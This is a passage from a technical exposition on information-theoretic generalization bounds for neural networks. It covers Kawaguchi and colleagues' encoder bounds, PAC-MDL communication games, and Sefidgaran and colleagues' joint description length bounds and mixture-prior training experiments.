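where I(encoder;S) is the mutual information between the trained encoder and the training set S. For the lookup encoder, the first term is almost zero and the second is about 6,200 bits. With 1,000 examples the root is about 2, so the theorem allows any gap and the counterexample does not contradict it.

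The proof starts with the fixed encoder:

1. For each class, list the typical encodings, leaving out the rare ones with unusually long codes. The list has about 2^(I(X;Z|Y) + C) entries, where C is a constant.
2. Show that encodings outside the list add only about 1/√n to the gap.
3. For encodings on the list, compare how often each one occurs in the training set with its true probability. The difference depends on the logarithm of the list's length, which brings I(X;Z|Y) out of the exponent.

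To cover a trained encoder, Kawaguchi and colleagues add a second list:

1. List the encoders that training is likely to produce. There are about 2^(I(encoder;S) + C′) of them, for another constant C′.
2. Apply the first theorem to every encoder on the list. This is allowed because the list does not depend on the particular training set.
3. Use the union bound, as in the proof of the Occam bound. This adds I(encoder;S) to the expression under the root.

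The theorem has a term for the encoder's weights but none for the decoder's. Short encodings limit how many cases the decoder can treat separately, which replaces a limit on its weights. In Hinton and Zemel's autoencoder, by contrast, the message had to include the decoder's weights but not the encoder's.

One can place the boundary between encoder and decoder after any layer, and the theorem's limit is the lowest that any placement gives. If the boundary is at the input, there is no encoder to describe, but the encodings are the full inputs. If it is at the output, the whole network is the encoder, the encoding term disappears, and the limit resembles Xu and Raginsky's. In between, moving the boundary towards the output shortens the encodings but adds weights to the encoder.

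I(encoder;S) differs from the quantity Achille and Soatto use for the information in the weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues object that Achille and Soatto's quantity depends only on α, the level of the noise that multiplies the weights. When α = 1, the quantity is zero by definition, however closely training has fitted the weights to the data.

### Small networks with a fixed amount of information

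Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the sum of the two terms predicts the gap better than the encoding term alone. In the first experiment, small networks sorted points in a plane into five classes, with 50 points for training and 250 for testing. The encodings were noisy, and training held the estimated I(X;Z) near 1.5 nats, about half its value without this constraint. The team trained 216 networks and discarded the 36 that classified less than 85 per cent of the training points correctly.

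Across the other 180 networks, the gap in loss had a correlation of 0.37 with I(X;Z), 0.38 with I(X;Z|Y) and 0.02 with the information in the encoder. Its correlation with the sum of the last two was 0.41, but only after they rescaled the encoder's information to have the same average as I(X;Z|Y). Without rescaling, the encoder term was so much larger that the sum's correlation was also 0.02. They justify rescaling on the grounds that the two terms were estimated by different methods. However, the theorem adds the two terms in bits, so the rescaled sum is not the quantity in the theorem. With only 180 networks, the increase from 0.38 to 0.41 could also be due to chance.

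Further tests gave mixed results:

| Networks | Encodings, I(X;Z given Y) | Encoder | Sum, as in the theorem | Sum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane, I(X;Z) held near 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The numbers are Pearson correlations with the gap in loss. A version of the sum was the best predictor in every row, but which version was best varied. In another test on points in a plane, with noiseless encodings sorted into bins, I(X;Z) alone had a correlation of 0.30, against 0.24 and 0.20 for the two sums. When the networks also had an information bottleneck penalty, no quantity had a correlation above 0.09.

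### Image networks

The second experiment used 540 deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. They differed in depth, batch size, strength of weight decay, random seed and choice of 15,000 training images, and had no penalty on their encodings. Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated the information at five points in each network, from the input to the last hidden layer. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the networks, and the Pearson correlation also measures how close the relation is to a straight line:

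| Quantity | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both terms, lowest layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Encodings alone, average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Encodings alone, lowest layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Weights alone, whole network | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Training loss, with its sign reversed | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The sum is the only measure of information with a high value in both columns. Its lead over the encodings in the first column is small and depends on the estimation method. Estimating the information in noiseless encodings requires assuming some noise, and the table uses the noise level that fits the encodings best. With another common choice of noise, the lowest encoding term alone reached a Pearson correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the best sum.

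The last row is a more serious problem because the training loss predicts the gap almost as well as the sum does. The networks that fitted their training images most closely also had the largest gaps. The training error predicted the gap in error rate better than the sum did, with a Pearson correlation of 0.88 against 0.76. Part of this relationship is automatic, since the gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Even so, the sum may mostly reflect how closely each network fitted its training images.

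The estimates are also far larger than the true amounts of information. In an average over 15,000 images, an encoding can carry at most ln 15,000 = 9.6 nats about which image produced it, but the estimates of I(X;Z|Y) for the network with the lowest test loss run from about 5,300 to 57,800. They are this large because Kawaguchi and colleagues replace the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is easier to compute and gives an upper bound. With the same noise for every image, this bound equals the total variance of the encodings divided by the variance of the noise. The experiment therefore measures how widely the encodings spread out, much as earlier binned estimates had measured clustering.

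### The size of the bound

Kawaguchi and colleagues do not calculate their bound for a real network, but their estimates indicate its rough size. For the network with the lowest test loss, the sum of the estimates for the encodings and the weights was smallest just after the first layer, where they were about 17,800 and 3,700. Divided by the 15,000 training images, this sum gives a square root of at least 1 before G₃ and the other terms are included. A root of 1 would limit the error rate only to within 100 percentage points, which is vacuous. More accurate estimates would be lower, but none are available.

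Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that the bound has deeper problems, one of which is that it counts noise. The G terms contain the entropy of the encoding's noise and of the randomness in training, and adding these to the mutual information gives the full entropies, H(Z|Y) + H(encoder). For example, the earlier encoder names the animal in a photograph correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the animal is the label, the encoding contains nothing else about the photograph, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero, but the bound still includes 0.469 bits of noise.

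They also doubt that I(encoder;S) stays bounded as the training set size n grows, since both the data and the trained encoder change with n. It usually grows even without memorization, because more data determine the weights more precisely. This is also why Urdshals and colleagues' code length has a λ ln n term.

Their third concern is G₃, which is the largest value over all labels y of

Σₖ loss(aₖ, y) · √[2K · P(aₖ|y)]

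where K is the number of classes and the sum runs over the typical encodings aₖ of class y. Most of these encodings may never occur in the training set, so G₃ depends on the network's errors on new data, which the bound is supposed to limit. Suppose each of ten classes has 1,024 equally likely encodings, or 10 bits, and the network mislabels a tenth of them. G₃ is then about 14. With 60,000 examples the main term alone is 15 points, more than the 9.3 points that the conjecture gives for 10 bits.

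If the network mislabels all of them, G₃ is 143, and in general it can grow like 2^(H/2), where H is the entropy of the encoding within a class. Moving this factor under the square root squares it to 2^H, the exponential that the theorem was supposed to remove. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays small if the terms of the sum, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially. Sefidgaran and colleagues point out that the terms may not fall off this way in general.

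### Infinite information and bins

A bound based on I(X;Z) is useless for a noiseless network with continuous inputs, because I(X;Z) is generally infinite. Shwartz-Ziv replies that computers store numbers with finite precision. That makes I(X;Z) finite but not informative, because it usually equals the entropy of the input throughout training, as in the tanh networks with 4,096 inputs.

Kawaguchi and colleagues instead apply their theorems to a copy of the network that rounds its encodings to a finite set of bins. If rounding changes the loss on any example by at most C, the original network's generalization gap is at most the copy's bound plus 2C. This answers an objection in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, that the estimated information depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. Wider bins lower the information but raise C, so changing the bins alone can't make the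 bound small.

Suppose the encodings are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and changing every number by 0.001 changes the loss by at most 0.01. With 15,000 examples, rounding the numbers to bins 0.0016 wide adds about 0.016 to the bound, and each rounded number takes up to 9.3 bits. Doubling the width saves one bit per number but doubles the added term. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a similar result for copies of the encodings with added noise. Rounding guarantees a finite bound, but the bound may not be useful, because an encoding of 100 numbers could still take 930 bits.

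### Simple and scrambled encodings

Another objection is that mutual information does not change when the encodings are renamed, as long as different encodings keep different names, even though the names can determine how easily a decoder learns. Using bins does not address this objection.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 for every number above 0.5. One encoder rounds the input down to one of 1,024 evenly spaced values. Another does the same and then shuffles the values with a fixed random permutation. Both give I(X;Z) = 10 bits and preserve the label exactly. After 100 training examples, a decoder that looks for a threshold gets less than 1 per cent of new inputs wrong on average with the first encoder. With the second, no threshold separates the classes. A decoder that memorizes a label for each value learns labels for only about 95 of the 1,024 values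 and has to guess the rest, so it gets about 45 per cent of new inputs wrong.

I(X;Z) also does not measure how simple an encoder is. Sefidgaran and colleagues use the threshold rule as an example. Its output contains one bit about the input, but so does the output of any rule that assigns half of the inputs to each class, however irregular the division. A penalty on I(X;Z) therefore does not favor the threshold over these other rules.

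Invertible networks show that short encodings are not necessary for good generalization either. In 2018, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that was as accurate as the best networks of the time, even though one can reconstruct the input from any of its layers. I(X;Z) is therefore the same for each layer. Shwartz-Ziv suggests that such networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information, and that the final classification step then discards the irrelevant part. If so, the layers make the decoder's task easier without shortening the encodings.

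## Counting the encodings of training and test inputs together

The lookup encoder's 500 memorized inputs barely affect I(X;Z) because it averages over a million possible inputs. Suppose one instead counts the bits for the encodings of only the 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 new ones. Half of the inputs then come from the training set, so memorized labels are easy to notice. A bound based on this count can hold for a learned encoder without a separate term for its weights. The idea was first worked out for labels.

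### Labels for a mixed pile

Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, connected several standard guarantees to a communication game, which Sefidgaran and colleagues describe as follows:

1. Alice has n training inputs with their labels and n test inputs without labels.
2. Bob has the same 2n inputs and no labels. They are in an order, such as alphabetical, that does not reveal which ones belong to the training set.
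3. Alice sends a string in a code they agreed on in advance, and Bob turns it into a guess for each of the 2n labels.

If Bob's guesses are right for every training input, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ [length of the string in bits + log₂(1/δ)] / n

With 1,000 training inputs, δ = 0.05 and a string of 100 bits, at most 10.4 per cent of the guesses for the test inputs are wrong.

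The proof resembles that of the Occam bound. A given string produces the same 2n guesses whichever inputs are in the training set. If b of the guesses are wrong, the string fits the training labels only if all b mistakes fall in the test half, which has probability at most 2^−b. The formula follows from allowing each string of length L a failure probability of δ · 2^−L and summing over all strings.

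The training and test inputs must be mixed so that Bob can't tell which are which. Suppose every true label is "yes" and Bob knows which inputs come from the training set. He and Alice could then use a one-digit code meaning "yes for the training inputs, no for the others". Bob's guesses would be right on all the training inputs and wrong on all the test inputs.

One way to play the game is to send the weights of a network. Bob runs the network on all 2n inputs, so the string is as long as the weight code. For a code of 8,000 bits and 60,000 training examples, the limit on test error is 13.3 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent under the Occam bound for a network without training errors. The limits differ because the game has only n test inputs, and the difference disappears as the test set grows.

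Alice can also use any other language that Bob understands. *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, a list of Langford's work on the subject, includes PAC-Bayes, Occam bounds and sample compression among the special cases. Sample compression applies when a learning method can rebuild all its predictions from a few training examples. If ten examples are enough, Alice can identify them among 2,000 inputs and give their labels in about 98 bits.

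### The threshold example

Sefidgaran and colleagues use a threshold classifier, which outputs 1 for every number at or above τ, to show the benefit of counting training and test inputs together. The threshold τ is a real number, so specifying it exactly could take infinitely many digits. But a threshold can split 2,000 training and test inputs in only 2,001 ways, so 11 bits are enough to identify the split. If the classifier makes no training errors, its test error is at most 1.5 per cent.

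Sending the 2,000 answers one at a time takes one bit each if both answers are equally common. I(X;Z) equals this rate when the encoding is the answer itself, and it stays at one bit per input however many inputs there are. The joint code takes 11 bits for 2,000 inputs and 21 bits for two million, because it uses the relation between answers on different inputs, which a code that treats each input separately cannot do.

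In place of the length of one string, Sefidgaran and colleagues use a KL divergence. They code many piles at once, as in the covering argument for I(X;Z), and Bob has to recover the network's predictions instead of the true labels. Their bound is an average over training sets:

expected gap ≤ √(2R/n)

R is the KL divergence from a coding prior over all 2n predictions to their actual distribution. For the threshold classifier, a prior that gives all 2,001 splits the same probability makes R at most 7.6 nats, so the gap is at most 12 points. This limit is weaker than the 1.5 points above because it also allows for training errors. Coding the predictions one at a time would make R 1,386 nats and the limit 166 points.

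If each training example is paired with a new one, the smallest possible R is the information that the predictions and true labels together give about which member of each pair was in the training set. It is zero if the network makes the same kinds of mistakes on training and new examples.

R is a poor training penalty because it acts directly on the predictions, and minimising it may leave a network that fits the training data badly. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore apply the count to the encodings, which leaves the decoder free to fit the labels.

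### The joint cost of the encodings

The pile now consists of the n training examples and a ghost sample, which is a second set of n labelled examples from the same source that exists only in the proof. The joint cost is the number of nats Alice needs to send all 2n encodings:

MDL = E[ KL( p(z₁, …, z₂ₙ | x₁, …, x₂ₙ, encoder) ‖ Q ) ]

The average is over training sets, ghost samples and any randomness in training. The coding prior Q may depend on the inputs, the labels and the trained encoder. This would usually make a guarantee worthless, but here Q must be symmetric, meaning that exchanging the encodings of two inputs with the same label does not change the probability that Q gives to the whole list. Q can therefore give cats encodings near 2 and dogs encodings near −2, but it cannot give training cats different encodings from new cats.

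For a classification task with K classes, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that

expected gap ≤ 2 √[(2 MDL + K + 2) / n] + ε

The term ε is zero if MDL counts the bits for the encoder itself, and may be positive if MDL counts them for an approximation of it. The proof has four steps:

1. Pair each training example with a ghost example that has the same label. The two samples rarely contain exactly the same number of each class, so a few examples remain without a partner. With 50,000 examples and ten equally common classes there are about 380 of them, and they are the reason for the K + 2.
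2. Imagine for a moment that the encodings come from Q. Exchanging the two encodings in a pair then makes no difference to their probability, so a mistake by the decoder is as likely to fall on the training example as on the ghost example. The gap behaves like the result of n coin tosses and is close to zero.
3. The real encodings come from the encoder. For any positive number λ, switching from one distribution to the other costs at most the KL divergence:

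   λ · gap ≤ MDL + (K + 2)/2 + 2λ²/n

4. Choose the λ that gives the lowest limit, which is ½ √[n(2 MDL + K + 2)].

The second step exchanges only the encodings and leaves the examples in place. Exchanging whole examples would change the training set, and therefore the trained decoder, and the proof would fail. Because only the encodings are exchanged, the proof works for any decoder, however many weights it has.

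### The lookup encoder under the joint count

The lookup encoder stores only the labels of its n = 1,000 training inputs. Together, the training set and a ghost sample of the same size contain about 1,000 inputs with the label 1. The 500 from the training set have the encoding 1, and the 500 from the ghost sample have the encoding 0. A symmetric prior can be restricted to encodings with 500 of each, but it has to give the same probability to every way of distributing them. There are about 2^995 ways, so the joint description length is about 690 nats, or 0.69n.

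This is almost exactly the 1,000 bits of labels that the encoder has memorized. The theorem then gives a vacuous limit of 235 points on the gap, as it should for a network that does no better than chance on new inputs.

The joint count also detects the encoder that gives each training input its own code and all other inputs one shared code. Its I(X;Z) was 0.021 bits, but its joint description length is about 6,600 nats, because any training code could equally well belong to any input with the same label.

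### How few bits the bound allows

A bound that also covers such encoders limits ordinary ones very strictly. For 50,000 training examples and ten classes, guaranteeing a gap below 50 points requires a joint description length of less than 1,557 nats, an average of less than 0.016 nats for each of the 100,000 encodings.

The limit of 0.016 nats applies only to what an encoding contains beyond the true label, because Q may depend on that label. Alemi and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits with roughly 10 to 100 bits per image, although 3.32 bits are enough to identify the digit. Those figures were measured against a fixed prior and are probably too high, but they would have to be too high by a factor of several hundred for the encodings to meet the limit.

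The joint cost also includes information unrelated to memorization. Suppose a classifier with two equally common classes uses its predicted label as the encoding, and is wrong on 5 per cent of the training inputs and 5 per cent of new ones. The gap is zero, but Alice still has to tell Bob which 5,000 of the 100,000 inputs have the wrong encoding, which takes about 19,800 nats. With that cost, the theorem limits the gap to 178 percentage points. The bound for predicted labels does better, at least in principle, because mistakes that are equally common in both halves give no information about which half an input came from.

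Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that the joint description length reflects how simple an encoder is, which I(X;Z) does not. This is true for predicted labels, where the prior can favour threshold splits because it may connect each label to its input, but it is much less clear for encodings. A symmetric prior must ignore which input of a class got which encoding, so for a noiseless encoder the shortest code depends only on how often each encoding occurs in each class. An encoder that rounds a number to one of 1,024 values therefore has the same joint description length as one that also shuffles those values, even though a decoder learns far more easily from the first.

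The joint code length is therefore closer to I(X;Z|Y) than the comparison with the threshold classifier suggests. The important difference is that I(X;Z|Y) averages over all possible inputs, while the joint code length is measured on a set in which half the inputs are training inputs.

### Rounding and clusters

Unlike I(X;Z), the joint cost is finite even for a noiseless encoder with continuous outputs, because a symmetric prior can always list the encodings that occur without specifying which input of a class each belongs to. The cost can still be large. With 50,000 training examples and ten classes, it is 8.2 nats per encoding if no two encodings are equal.

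The ε in the theorem allows a shorter code because one may count the bits for an approximate encoder, such as one with rounded or noisy outputs, as long as its expected gap is at most ε smaller than the original's. The decoder still receives the exact encodings, whereas with ordinary noise in a network it has to work from noisy encodings.

Sefidgaran and colleagues use this to explain why clustered encodings might go with good generalization, a pattern that researchers call geometric compression. In their example the input x is a number between 0 and 1, and the encoding is

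−1 + x/5 if x is below 0.5, and 1 + x/5 if it is above.

The exact encoding determines x and contains infinitely many bits. But every encoding lies between −1 and −0.9 or between 1.1 and 1.2, so replacing each one with the midpoint of its interval changes it by at most 0.05 and leaves a single bit. If the decoder only checks whether the encoding is positive, its predictions do not change and ε is zero.

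How much this bit adds to the description length depends on the labels. If the two clusters are the two classes, the rounded encodings add nothing under a symmetric prior. If each class is spread evenly over both clusters, they add about 0.69 nats each, which is far too many for a useful guarantee. So the clusters have to follow the classes as well as be tight.

### A bound without the square root

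Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, improved the bound for networks with few training errors. The new version compares the two error rates with the function

h_D(a, b) = 2h((a + b)/2) − h(a) − h(b)

where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. If one splits a pile of 2n inputs at random, the chance that the halves have error rates a and b is roughly 2^(−n · h_D(a,b)). The bound is

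E[h_D(test error, training error)] ≤ (MDL + log₂ n)/n + r

where r is a correction for the different numbers of each class in the two samples. The paper defines h with base-2 logarithms, so MDL has to be in bits here. Combining that function with a cost in nats would make the statement false.

Without training errors, h_D(a, 0) is at least a, so the gap is at most about MDL/n, the same form as Blum and Langford's formula. With many training errors, h_D is only about as large as the square of the gap, so the bound again has a square root, though with a better constant than before. The 2025 paper quotes the older bound without the leading factor of 2 that the proof requires, so the improvement is larger than the quoted formula implies.

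By the simple formula, a guarantee of 50 points allows 0.25 bits, or 0.17 nats, per encoding. The exact function allows a little more, and the correction r takes part of it back. For 50,000 training examples, ten equally common classes and no training errors, the limits in nats per encoding are roughly these:

| Guaranteed limit on the gap | Square-root bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.016 | 0.19 |
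| 10 points | 0.0006 | 0.022 |

The correction r is about a tenth of the total in the first row and more than a third in the second, so it matters for the guarantees we would most want, though Sefidgaran and colleagues treat it as negligible in practice. Even if the encodings had zero description length, the correction alone would keep the limit at nearly 2 points.

The new bound still holds for the lookup encoder, limiting its gap to about 78 points when the true gap is 50. For the classifier that is wrong on 5 per cent of all inputs, the limit falls from 178 points to about 56. That limit is no longer vacuous in the strict sense, but it is still far above the true gap of zero.

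### Training with learned priors

Both papers turn the joint cost into a training penalty. The variational information bottleneck uses one standard Gaussian as the prior for every input. Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced it with five Gaussians for each class, and updated their means and widths to follow the encodings during training. Each encoding's cost is its KL divergence from the closest Gaussian of its class. A second version adds noise to the encodings before calculating this cost, but gives the decoder the encodings without the extra noise.

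A small image network with encodings of 64 numbers was trained on CIFAR-10 five times for each setting. Its best test accuracy was 62.5 per cent with the standard Gaussian, 64 per cent with the class-dependent priors and 65 per cent when the penalty also used the extra noise.

These priors do not quite satisfy the theorem. Which of the five Gaussians is closest depends on the particular encoding, so a receiver would have to know which one was chosen. Specifying the choice takes up to ln 5 = 1.61 nats, about eight times the 0.19 nats in the table, and the penalty does not include these extra nats.

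The 2025 method fixes this by using a proper mixture. For a given set of encodings with Gaussian noise, the prior with the lowest total cost is their average, which is itself a mixture with one Gaussian per input. Sefidgaran and colleagues approximate it with M Gaussians for each class. The cost of an encoding then has the same upper limit that Hinton and van Camp used for weights under a mixture prior, −ln Σₘ αₘ exp(−KLₘ), where αₘ is the share of the m-th Gaussian and KLₘ the cost relative to it alone. The prior and the network learn together, and each training step updates the prior in three stages:

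1. For each encoding in the batch, calculate how much each Gaussian of its class contributes, giving more to those with a large share and a low KL cost.
2. Find the means, widths and shares that would suit these encodings best.
3. Move the prior a small part of the way there and add some random noise to the means and widths, so that it depends less on individual training examples.

In the version with extra noise in the penalty, the first stage resembles attention, the operation in Transformers that sets how much each part of a text influences another. The contributions depend on scaled products between the encoding and the centres of the Gaussians.

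The experiments used this noisy version, and averaged the upper limit with an estimated lower one. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, as an average of five runs at the best penalty strength:

| Network and images | No penalty | Standard Gaussian | Class-dependent priors | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Small network, USPS digits | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
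| Small network, INTEL photographs | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

The order of the four methods is the same in every row, which is hard to explain by chance. The mixture gained between 1.5 and 6.9 points over no penalty, while the standard Gaussian gained at most 1.4. But the networks were weak by the standards of the field. Blier and Ollivier had already reported 93 per cent on CIFAR-10 in 2018, so it is unclear how much the penalty would add to a well-tuned network. Choosing the best result for each method also favours the mixture, which has more settings to tune than the standard Gaussian.

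### How far the gains test the theory

The link between these results and the theorems has an important weakness. The joint description length covers the encodings of both training and ghost inputs, but there are no ghost inputs during training, so both methods penalise only the encodings of the training inputs. Sefidgaran and colleagues suggest that updating the priors slowly partly makes up for this because the priors then reflect many batches instead of only the current one, but all of those batches come from the training set.

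For the lookup encoder, a class-dependent prior can place one very narrow Gaussian on each label, which reduces the penalty almost to zero even though the true joint description length is 0.69n nats. All of that length comes from comparing the training inputs with new ones, and the penalty omits this comparison.

A second gap is that a prior fitted to the training encodings may not be symmetric. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that their bound survives small violations, in two ways. One uses differential privacy, a limit on how much any single training example may influence the prior. The other allows the symmetry to fail with probability δ, and adds

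ln(δ · e^(2n) + n · e^s) / n

to the bound in nats in place of (ln n)/n, where s measures how far the prior may depart from symmetry the rest of the time. The factor e^(2n) makes this much less forgiving than it looks. With 50,000 examples, the bound is vacuous unless δ is smaller than about e^(−30,000). They leave it to future work to find out how far their learned mixture departs from symmetry.

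There is also a simpler explanation for the gains. The standard Gaussian penalises an encoding for being far from zero even if its position reveals nothing about the input beyond its class. A mixture with several centres for each class removes that penalty and pulls the encodings of a class together, which may help the decoder whether or not the joint cost controls the gap. Blundell and colleagues found that a mixture prior on weights also did better than a single Gaussian.

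A more direct test would calculate the joint description length for each of many trained networks and check whether it predicts their generalization gaps, as Kawaguchi and colleagues did for their two terms. This requires new inputs, and also their labels if the prior depends on the class. With those labels, the gap can be measured without a bound. A prior that ignores the labels needs only the inputs, but an encoding that identifies one of ten classes then takes 2.3 nats, more than ten times what even the newer bound allows if it is to guarantee a gap of at most 50 points.
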